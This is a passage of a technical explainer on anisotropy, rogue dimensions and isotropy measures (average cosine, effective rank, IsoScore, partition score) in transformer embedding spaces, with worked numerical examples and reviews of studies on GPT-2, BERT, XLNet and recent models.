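# Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and whitening in transformer embedding spaces

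## Context vectors, unembedding vectors and cosine similarity

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its intermediate computations use vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers treat each vector as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. They measure the angles between arrows, look for directions associated with a property such as gender or truthfulness, and shift vectors along those directions to change what the model writes.

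Transformer embedding vectors are spread unevenly. Most of them share a large common component, and a few coordinates or directions account for most of the differences between them. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and its absence isotropy. Anisotropy can make the standard measure of similarity between two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, depend almost entirely on those few directions. Corrections range from subtracting the average vector to whitening, which transforms the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

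### From text to next-token probabilities

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, has about 32,000 of them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector at one token position after layer ℓ is a running total:

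h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (all updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

The uncertainty analysis in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) starts from the same equation. The running total is usually called the residual stream, and an intermediate activation is its value at one token position after one of the model's earlier layers. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studies a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates, so a ten-token text produces 120 vectors, not counting the ten starting ones.

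A transformer predicts the next token from a single vector, the one at the last position after the last layer. This is the context vector, λ(x), where x is the whole text so far. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines it this way. In GPT-2 and similar models, a final normalisation step rescales the vector before the prediction, as *VISIT* (2023) describes, so strictly λ(x) is the vector after that step.

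The model also stores one fixed vector for each vocabulary token y, the unembedding vector γ(y). Training sets it once, and it does not depend on the text. The score of token y is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The usual notation for this is λ(x)ᵀγ(y). A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write as

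P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

The context vector λ(x) is also called the embedding vector. Suppose a toy model has two coordinates and three tokens, and the text "Long live the" has the context vector (2, −1). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "king", (1, 1) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "table". Their dot products with the context vector are the scores 2, 1 and −2. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

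For a given context vector, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their unembedding vectors. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is (0, 1). Its dot product with the context vector (2, −1) is −1, so the probability of "queen" is e⁻¹, or 0.37, times that of "king". Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector therefore doesn't change the model's output. For example, adding (50, 0) to all three would raise every score by 100 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

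Intermediate activations have no such direct relation to the vocabulary, because more layers still act on them before the readout. Researchers sometimes multiply them by the unembedding vectors anyway, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, known as the logit lens, fails to give plausible predictions in some models, according to Ferrando and colleagues. So a result about context vectors and unembedding vectors may not extend to intermediate activations, and Park and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

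### Length, angle and spread

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself. The vector (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity of two vectors, or cosine for short, is their dot product divided by the product of their norms:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (|u| |v|)

The dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 and both norms are 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite ways, and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are. It does not depend on length, so (30, 40) has the same cosine with (4, 3) as (3, 4) has. The softmax readout does depend on length. Doubling the context vector in the toy model to (4, −2) raises the probability of "king" from 0.72 to 0.88.

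Three more terms describe a whole set of vectors. Take the four points (7, 3), (3, −1), (6, 0) and (4, 2). Their mean vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate average, (5, 1). Subtracting it, which is known as centring, leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a coordinate is the average of its squared values after centring, which is 2.5 for both coordinates here. The covariance of two coordinates is the average of their product, here (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, and it is positive because the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects all these numbers in a square table:

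| | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| coordinate 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The variance along any unit vector w is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, the second is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example, the first points along (1, 1) and has variance 4, and the second points along (1, −1) and has variance 1. The first direction thus holds 80% of the variance although the two coordinates have equal variance, so inspecting single coordinates can miss an uneven spread. The spread in real models is much more uneven. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports activations with 8,192 coordinates whose effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance, is below 100.

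Work on language models uses two different covariance matrices. The activation covariance, Σ, is the covariance of context vectors or intermediate activations over a body of text. The unembedding covariance, Cov(γ), is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, and it requires no text to compute.

### Probes, steering vectors and concept directions

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text by taking the dot product of the model's vectors with one learned direction. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a running model's activations to change its output.

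In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the same data to find directions for detecting and steering behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected pairs of texts that did and did not show a behaviour, such as deception, and found a direction from each set in two ways. They used logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best separates the two groups, and they also subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. Logistic regression detected deception better and the difference of averages steered it better, while the reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The best direction for detecting a behaviour therefore need not be the best one for producing it. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows that the vectors correlate with a property, but the model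 may not use that information.

A concept direction is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of word pairs that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. It works as a probe on context vectors because the ratio of two token probabilities depends on the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues point to an advantage over a trained probe. If French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also partly detect maleness, while a direction computed from word pairs would not pick up that correlation. To turn a concept direction into a steering vector, they use the causal inner product, a generalised dot product.

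### What researchers compare with cosine

The oldest use of cosine similarity with embeddings is comparing words. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) ranked word pairs by the cosine of their vectors and compared the ranking with human similarity ratings, a standard test for word vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel list later uses on transformer vectors, including tracking changes in word meaning, looking for social bias and grading machine-written text.

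Researchers use the cosine similarity between two probes to test whether they have picked up the same thing. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) evaluated this test in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Across models from the Llama and Qwen families, the cosine between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on another explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in how well the first probe worked on the second dataset.

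Steering research uses cosine similarity to evaluate steering vectors and to compare directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of contrasting examples, and treats a high average as a sign that one direction represents all the pairs well. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) makes two trait directions orthogonal only when their cosine exceeds 0.5, because making all the directions orthogonal weakened steering too much. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses cosine to compare trait vectors with the leading principal components of the whole set of traits, in models from three developers.

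The most mechanical use of cosine similarity is with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Two training runs with different random starts produce different dictionaries, so researchers need a rule for when two features are the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both count a match at a cosine of 0.7 or more. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) instead compares features with probe directions, and finds that the features closest to the probe tend to rank among the best candidates for steering.

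A cosine cutoff of 0.7 may be less strict than it sounds, because vectors in a transformer are not spread evenly over all directions. If they were, two random vectors in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04, in size.

### A shared offset and a high-variance coordinate

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, warned against using cosine similarity blindly. They proved that, for a family of linear models, it can give arbitrary results that depend on technical choices in training. In transformers, two more specific faults cause most of the problems, and small examples can show both.

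The vectors u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) have dot product 100 and norm √101 each, so their cosine is 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Subtracting the part they share, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The near-perfect similarity came entirely from the shared first coordinate. If v is instead (10, −1, 0), whose remaining part is the exact opposite of u's, the cosine is still 99/101 ≈ 0.98. The shared offset compresses the whole range from opposite to identical into the interval between 0.98 and 1. The pairs keep their order in this example, but a fixed cutoff such as 0.7 no longer separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones, because they all exceed it.

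In practice the shared part is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the mean vector over a sample. The sample must be large. The mean of u and v alone is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting that would give a cosine of −1, which is as wrong as 0.99.

Centring does not fix the other fault. Consider the four vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. The first and second vectors have opposite second coordinates and a cosine of 0.98. The first and third have the same second coordinate and a cosine of −0.98. The cosine depends almost entirely on the sign of the first coordinate. If the second coordinate carried the meaning, the ranking of pairs would be wrong as well as the scale. The average cosine over random pairs drawn with replacement is 0, so it would not reveal the problem. Standardising (centring, then dividing each coordinate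 by its standard deviation) and whitening fix this by shrinking the first coordinate relative to the second.

This distinction determines which comparisons the shared offset can affect. The offset cancels in concept directions and in steering vectors computed from a difference of averages, because both are differences. For example, u − v is (0, 1, −1), which no longer contains the 10. Mu and Viswanath saw signs of this in word vectors. Removing the mean and the top principal components improved their results by 2.8 to 4.5% on sorting words into categories but by only 0.4% on word analogies. They suggested that the subtraction inside the analogy task had already removed part of the problem.

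A high-variance coordinate can leave substantial noise in an average difference. Suppose a concept shifts the second coordinate by 1, while the first varies at random with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the differences over 100 unmatched pairs still leaves noise of about 10 × √2/√100 = 1.4 in the first coordinate, which is larger than the concept's shift in the second. Two researchers with separate samples might then get (1.4, 1) and (−1.4, 1) for the same concept, with a cosine similarity of −0.32. Matched pairs, in which the two texts differ only in the concept, reduce this noise to the extent that both texts have similar values in the first coordinate.

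Both faults occur in real vectors. Mu and Viswanath found them in word vectors that predate transformers. The mean of the word2vec vectors they tested had a norm of 0.69, while the vectors themselves had an average norm of 2.04. If all the vectors had equal length, the average cosine of random pairs would be about (0.69/2.04)², or 0.11, which is mild. After they removed the mean, much of the squared length of most word vectors still lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions. In transformers, Timkey and van Schijndel traced the problem to what they called rogue dimensions, single coordinates whose mean or variance is so large that they dominate the cosine. Subtracting the mean brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in most of their models. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and of XLNet, another language model of the same size, where one to three coordinates of exceptionally high variance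 still dominated the cosine.

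## Measuring how unevenly the vectors spread

The usual measure of unevenness is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors from one layer. This is the layer's mean-cosine anisotropy. It is 0 if the vectors point equally in all directions and approaches 1 as they come to point the same way.

A short calculation shows what this average can detect. Divide every vector by its norm, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product. For two independent random draws, the average dot product equals the dot product of the mean vector with itself:

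mean-cosine anisotropy = |mean of the length-1 vectors|²

The measure detects a shared offset but misses a high-variance coordinate whose positive and negative values cancel in the mean. Measures based on variance miss the offset instead, and much of the disagreement about how anisotropic transformers are comes from comparing results from the two kinds.

### Average cosine in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

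The debate about anisotropy in BERT-type models began with Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), according to *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), a study of word vectors for research on the history of science. Ethayarajh compared three models that give a word a different vector in each sentence: ELMo, an older recurrent network with two hidden layers, and the 12-layer versions of two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. BERT uses the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-2 uses only those to the left.

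The text came from the SemEval sentence-similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five contexts and estimated the average cosine similarity in each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher values in higher layers, with exceptions such as BERT's second-to-last layer, which was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores the context, was isotropic.

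Ethayarajh described these vectors as occupying a "narrow cone", a description he credits to Mimno and Thompson's 2017 work on older word vectors. The formula above gives the cone's width. If every vector makes the same angle θ with a common axis and is otherwise random, the average cosine is cos²θ. An average of 0.6 means an angle of 39°, and an average of 0.99 means 6°. Isotropic vectors in 768 dimensions would make angles within a few degrees of 90° with any fixed axis, so even the 39° cone is far from an even spread.

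Ethayarajh's main question was how much a word's vector changes with its context. He measured this with self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context hardly matters if random words have an average cosine near 0, but if their average is 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. He therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the self-similarities in that layer.

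Subtracting the baseline moves the zero point but leaves the scale compressed. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so the adjusted value cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. Suppose all vectors have equal length and differ only in directions perpendicular to their mean. Then the cosine between two vectors equals m + (1 − m)c, where m is the baseline and c is their cosine after centring. With c = 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.2 in a layer where m is 0.6, but 0.005 where m is 0.99. Dividing by 1 − m would recover 0.5 in both layers.

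Ethayarajh found that adjusted self-similarity falls towards the upper layers and that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific. But with a baseline near 1, adjusted self-similarity in that layer would be close to 0 regardless of how much each word's vectors varied with context. The same limit affects his estimate that, after adjustment, one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors. The finding may still be right, but these adjusted numbers can't establish it for GPT-2's top layers.

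### Measures based on variance

The alternative is to ignore the mean and look at the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along the principal components. If the spread is even, they are all equal.

The simplest measure of uneven spread is the share of the total variance in the top few components. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, computed it for the top ten components in every layer of four models with 768 coordinates. In GPT-2 the top ten held up to 97% of the variance, most of it in the first component, especially in layers 3 to 8. In BERT they held 17 to 24%, which is 13 to 18 times the 1.3% (10/768) that ten components would hold if the variance were spread evenly. Bihani and Rayz describe BERT's spread as fairly uniform, which is true only in comparison with GPT-2.

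The share depends on how many components one chooses to count. Effective rank avoids that choice. Several definitions are in use, and a common one is

k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The effective rank k equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The four-point example in the first section had variances 4 and 1 along its principal components, so k = 25/17 = 1.47 out of 2. If the first component holds a fraction p of the variance, k can be at most 1/p². Bihani and Rayz found 66.1% of the variance in the first component of XLNet's final layer, so its effective rank is at most 2.3 out of 768.

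Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a score that runs from 0 to 1. Their procedure rotates the data onto its principal components, scales the list of variances to a standard length, measures its distance from a list of ones, and rescales the result twice. Most of these steps cancel, and the score reduces to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

with the effective rank k as above. IsoScore is thus effective rank on a scale that allows comparison between spaces of different dimension. A score of 0.5 means that the vectors spread as if they filled about half the available dimensions evenly.

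Intrinsic dimension, another common measure, can miss uneven variance altogether. It estimates how many dimensions a cloud of points has at close range. Rudman and colleagues applied it to three two-dimensional clouds in which one direction had 1, 3 and 75 times the variance of the other. The estimate was 2 for all three, while the effective rank fell from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.03.

### The partition-function test

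Mu and Viswanath used a measure that responds to both the mean and the variances. For a unit vector c, they define

Z(c) = Σ exp(cᵀv), summed over all vectors v in the set.

Z(c) is large when many vectors reach far in the direction of c. If the set is isotropic, Z(c) should be about the same in every direction, so they take the ratio

I = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)),

which lies between 0 and 1. Expanding the exponential shows what the ratio depends on. With N vectors,

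Z(c) = N + cᵀ(sum of all v) + ½ Σ(cᵀv)² + …

The second term is constant across directions only if the mean is zero, and the third only if the vectors spread equally in every direction, so a score of 1 requires both conditions. Mu and Viswanath measured scores of 0.7 for word2vec's static vectors and 0.065 for GloVe's. Removing the mean and the top two or three principal components raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.6.

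Nobody can check every direction, so they evaluate Z only along the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where the rows of V are the word vectors. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and Z(c) generally differs from Z(−c), so the score can depend on which sign is used. This may explain why Rudman and colleagues found that rotating a cloud of vectors, which should not affect its score, changed the score from 0.445 to 0.673.

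The ratio also depends on the length of the vectors. As the vectors in any set shrink toward zero, every exponential approaches 1, so the ratio does too, whatever the set's shape. The ratios for two models are therefore not comparable if their vectors differ in length.

### Two small data sets on which the measures disagree

Four points are enough to show the disagreement. The offset set is (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1), a small square far from the origin. The stretched set is the high-variance example from the first section: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The average cosine is taken over pairs drawn at random with replacement, and the partition score uses all directions.

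| Measure | Offset set | Stretched set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-cosine anisotropy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Variance in the first component | 50% | 99% |
| Effective rank (of 2) | 2 | 1.02 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.02 |
| Partition score | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

By average cosine, the offset set is almost as anisotropic as possible and the stretched set is perfectly isotropic. IsoScore gives the opposite result. Both sets are anisotropic by the partition score, but that score rises from 0.0001 to 0.65 for the stretched set when its vectors are divided by ten, even though this changes no angles.

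Rudman and colleagues hold that isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix alone, so a measure that depends on the mean does not measure isotropy. They tested five measures against six requirements, including invariance to the mean, overall scale and rotation, and only IsoScore met all six. The requirements follow from their definition, though, so the test mainly shows that IsoScore fits that definition. Ethayarajh instead used isotropy to mean that the vectors are uniformly distributed in direction from the origin. Both kinds of isotropy matter when comparing raw vectors by cosine, since lacking either can ruin the comparison.

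Conclusions about real models depend on which measure is used. Rudman and colleagues ran GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on text from Wikipedia. Every IsoScore was below 0.18, and GPT and GPT-2 scored so low that their vectors evenly filled barely one dimension. The scores did not fall significantly from early to late layers, which contradicts the claim that anisotropy grows with depth. Average cosine can rise while IsoScore stays flat if the shared offset grows and the variances keep their proportions.

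They also dispute the claim that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Their average cosines were much closer to 0 than earlier ones, and they suspect sampling noise in the earlier studies, which used as few as 1,000 pairs where they used 250,000. Sampling noise seems too small to explain a large gap. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Differences in the text or in the processing of the models could matter more. Their other argument, that unequal variances do not by themselves produce a cone, is sounder. The stretched set, for example, is extremely uneven, but its points lie on both sides of the origin.

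### Round clusters in an uneven space

A set can also be uneven overall when each of its clusters is spread evenly. Adding to the offset set its mirror image, centred on (−10, 0), gives eight points in two clusters. The first coordinate then has variance 101 and the second has variance 1, so the whole set has an IsoScore of 0.02, although each cluster scores 1 when centred on its own mean. In general, the covariance of a set is the average covariance within its clusters plus the covariance of the cluster centres, and here the centres cause nearly all the unevenness.

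The average cosine is misleading in a different way in this example, because it is 0 over all eight points but 0.99 inside each cluster. Bihani and Rayz's data show a similar pattern for ELECTRA, a model related to BERT. Its average cosine was low, but a plot of its vectors along the top two components showed dense, well-separated clumps.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds) in the vectors of models such as BERT. They argued that the vectors are isotropic within them, even though the space as a whole is strongly anisotropic. They offered this as an explanation for why the models work so well when most of their vectors are nearly alike. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* lists several later papers with compatible findings.

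In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) confirmed this for two models but not for a third. They grouped vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method, subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors, and computed the partition score.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.00005 | 0.000003 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
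| One mean subtracted from all | 0.010 | 0.015 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 0.262 | 0.603 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

Centring made GPT-2's score worse, and even with 20 clusters the vectors stayed spread along what looks like a line in a two-dimensional plot. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they relied on cosine. When vectors are spread along a line through the origin, some point one way and some the other, so their average cosine is near 0 and they appear isotropic.

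GPT-2's partition scores depend on the length of its vectors as well as their direction. If no vector in a set is longer than R, the score cannot fall below e⁻²ᴿ, so a score of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ requires at least one vector with a length of about 200 or more. Rudman and colleagues found entries as high as 198 in GPT-2's mean vector. We therefore can't use the table to work out how many times more uneven GPT-2 is than BERT.

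The rise in BERT and RoBERTa's partition scores after clustering is also weaker evidence for natural round clusters than it appears. K-means tends to cut a cloud across its longest direction, which makes the pieces rounder than the whole even if the cloud has no natural divisions. Centring each cluster also shortens the vectors, which by itself pushes the score towards 1. As a control, one could cluster random points with the same overall covariance and see how much their score rises.

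Real clusters limit global isotropy. Twenty cluster centres span at most 19 dimensions, so if they are far apart, those 19 dimensions will have far more variance than the other 749 in a 768-dimensional space. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Mickus and colleagues that fully isotropic spaces are not always compatible with clusters or with the aims of linear classification. Its review of the debate describes anisotropy as no longer simply a defect, and some of the older conclusions as dependent on brittle measures.

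### Input and unembedding vectors

All of these results concern vectors that a model computes from text, not the vectors in its vocabulary tables. A tied model uses one such table both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, while an untied model learns separate input embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 is tied, as are the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but those with 8 billion or more are untied.

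Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different sizes within each family. They picked 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated the cosines across models. Most correlations were high, but the input embeddings of the untied Llama 3 models correlated poorly, even though their unembeddings correlated well. The two matrices of an untied model can thus have quite different geometry, so measurements of one may not hold for the other.

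Shravan (2026) cites a finding by Lopardo and colleagues (2026) that a tied matrix resembles the unembedding matrix of a comparable untied model more than it resembles that model's input matrix. For questions about unembedding vectors, a tied matrix therefore seems to be a better guide than the input matrix of an untied model, which is a poor one.

Average cosine is also an odd measure for unembedding vectors, because their mean has no effect on the output. The three unembedding vectors of the first section's toy model have a mean-cosine anisotropy of 0.11, and the harmless shift by (50, 0) raises it above 0.999. Two untied models with identical behaviour could therefore have very different values. Variance-based measures do not change under this shift. In a tied model, the shift would also change the input vectors, so the mean does affect behaviour.

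Lee and colleagues also measured local spread by taking each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counting the principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance. Tokens they sampled from GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, needed between 508 and 635. They interpret this as a sign that token vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface. But points from an isotropic random cloud needed 611 by the same method, so most of the drop from 1,024 comes from the cutoff and the number of neighbours. Only the tokens that needed well under 611 show local structure, and these were mostly numbers and words with close relatives, such as "police" with "cops" and "Officers".

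### Measurements on models from 2024 to 2026

The widest recent comparison of input embedding tables is in *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), which proposes a replacement for such tables and measures six public models. Shravan reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, excluding the very small SmolLM2-135M. This comparison uses the norm of the mean vector. Shravan describes it as the norm for the centred table, but a centred table has a mean of zero, so the figure must describe the raw one. Shravan also gives the average cosine over random pairs, which ranks the models quite differently.

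| Model | Tied or untied, as Shravan lists it | Norm of mean vector | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | tied | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | untied | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Multiplying every vector in a table by 60 multiplies the norm of the mean by 60 without changing any angle. If the vectors in a table all had the same length, that length would be the norm of the mean divided by the square root of the average cosine. This formula gives a length of about 100 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, so most of the factor of 60 probably comes from vector length. GPT-OSS-120B has an unremarkable average cosine, and SmolLM2-135M is the outlier on that measure.

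Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high value to its small size and limited training. But the same paper lists about 2 trillion training tokens for both SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-1B, and Gemma's average cosine is only 0.06, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The two untied tables have the lowest values, but they also belong to two of the largest models, and six models are too few to separate the effect of tying from that of size.

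All of these averages except SmolLM2's are far below the 0.6 and higher that Ethayarajh reported for GPT-2. This difference doesn't establish that newer models have become isotropic, because Ethayarajh measured hidden layers and Shravan measured input tables. An average cosine of 0.01 also doesn't determine how the variance is distributed.

Hidden-layer activations in recent models still appear to spread very unevenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimensionality below 100 out of 8,192. If that measure is comparable to the effective rank k, the IsoScore of those activations is about 0.01 or lower. Further training can noticeably change a layer's anisotropy. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* tracked the average cosine of Astro-HEP-BERT, an existing BERT trained further on physics texts, and found that it fell by about 0.1 in the first pass through the data and by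 less in later passes.

Bernas and colleagues measured another kind of spread, which is how far each token's input vector moves between training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In two EuroBERT models the correlation was weak, at −0.2 and 0.1. None of these recent figures gives the variances of the unembedding vectors in an untied model, which the causal inner product depends on.

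## How a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity

An average cosine of 0.9 means that a layer's vectors point in similar directions, but it doesn't identify which of their 768 coordinates cause this. To find those coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine, then removed the largest contributors to see how much the cosines changed. They also zeroed coordinates inside the running models to see how much the predictions changed.

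### Splitting the cosine into shares

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is one too:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(|u||v|) + u₂v₂/(|u||v|) + … + u_d v_d/(|u||v|)

Each term is one coordinate's contribution. For the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) from the first section, the contributions are 100/101, 0 and 0, so the whole cosine comes from the shared first coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel ran each model on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in sequences of 128 tokens. In every layer they drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the pairs' cosine similarity. The sum of these averages is the layer's mean-cosine anisotropy, and dividing each average by that sum gives the coordinate's share. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

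| Vectors | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

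XLNet is the most extreme case. In its last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 coordinates have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. A typical vector therefore extends 180 units along one axis and only about 0.77 × √767 ≈ 21 units in all the other directions combined.

The pattern also appears before the last layers. In GPT-2, three coordinates account for between 64% and 79% of the average cosine in every layer from 1 to 10. In XLNet, the average cosine rises from 0.02 in layer 1 to 0.51 in layer 6, where one coordinate accounts for 91% of it. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five coordinates, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model.

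Their GPT-2 averages are also relevant to the dispute over Ethayarajh's numbers. They range from 0.46 to 0.61 in layers 2 to 8, not far from his 0.6, and with 500,000 pairs, sampling noise can't explain these values.

For independent random pairs, a coordinate's average contribution to the cosine equals the square of its mean after every vector has been scaled to length 1. This is the previous section's formula for mean-cosine anisotropy applied to one coordinate at a time, so it also misses coordinates whose positive and negative values cancel. It gives a huge share to a coordinate that is 180 for every token, although this constant barely changes the order of the pairs. The shares show which coordinates make the average cosine high, but not whether the cosine still reflects the others.

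### Removing the largest coordinates

To measure how much a few coordinates affect cosine similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosine of each random pair of embeddings twice, once with all the coordinates and once without the top one, three or five. They then calculated the squared correlation, r², between the two sets of cosines. This value is near 1 if the remaining coordinates give almost the same pattern of high and low similarities, and near 0 if the pattern came from the removed ones.

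| Vectors | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate supplies 88% of the average cosine, and the other 767 explain less than 5% of the variation in cosine between pairs. The second result is stronger, because it means that one coordinate largely determines which pairs look similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the average cosine, but cosines computed without it still match the originals with an r² of 0.82. The next two coordinates together supply only 21%, but removing all three lowers the r² to 0.23. Either the top coordinate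 is nearly constant, or the other two vary with it and preserve the same pattern when it is removed.

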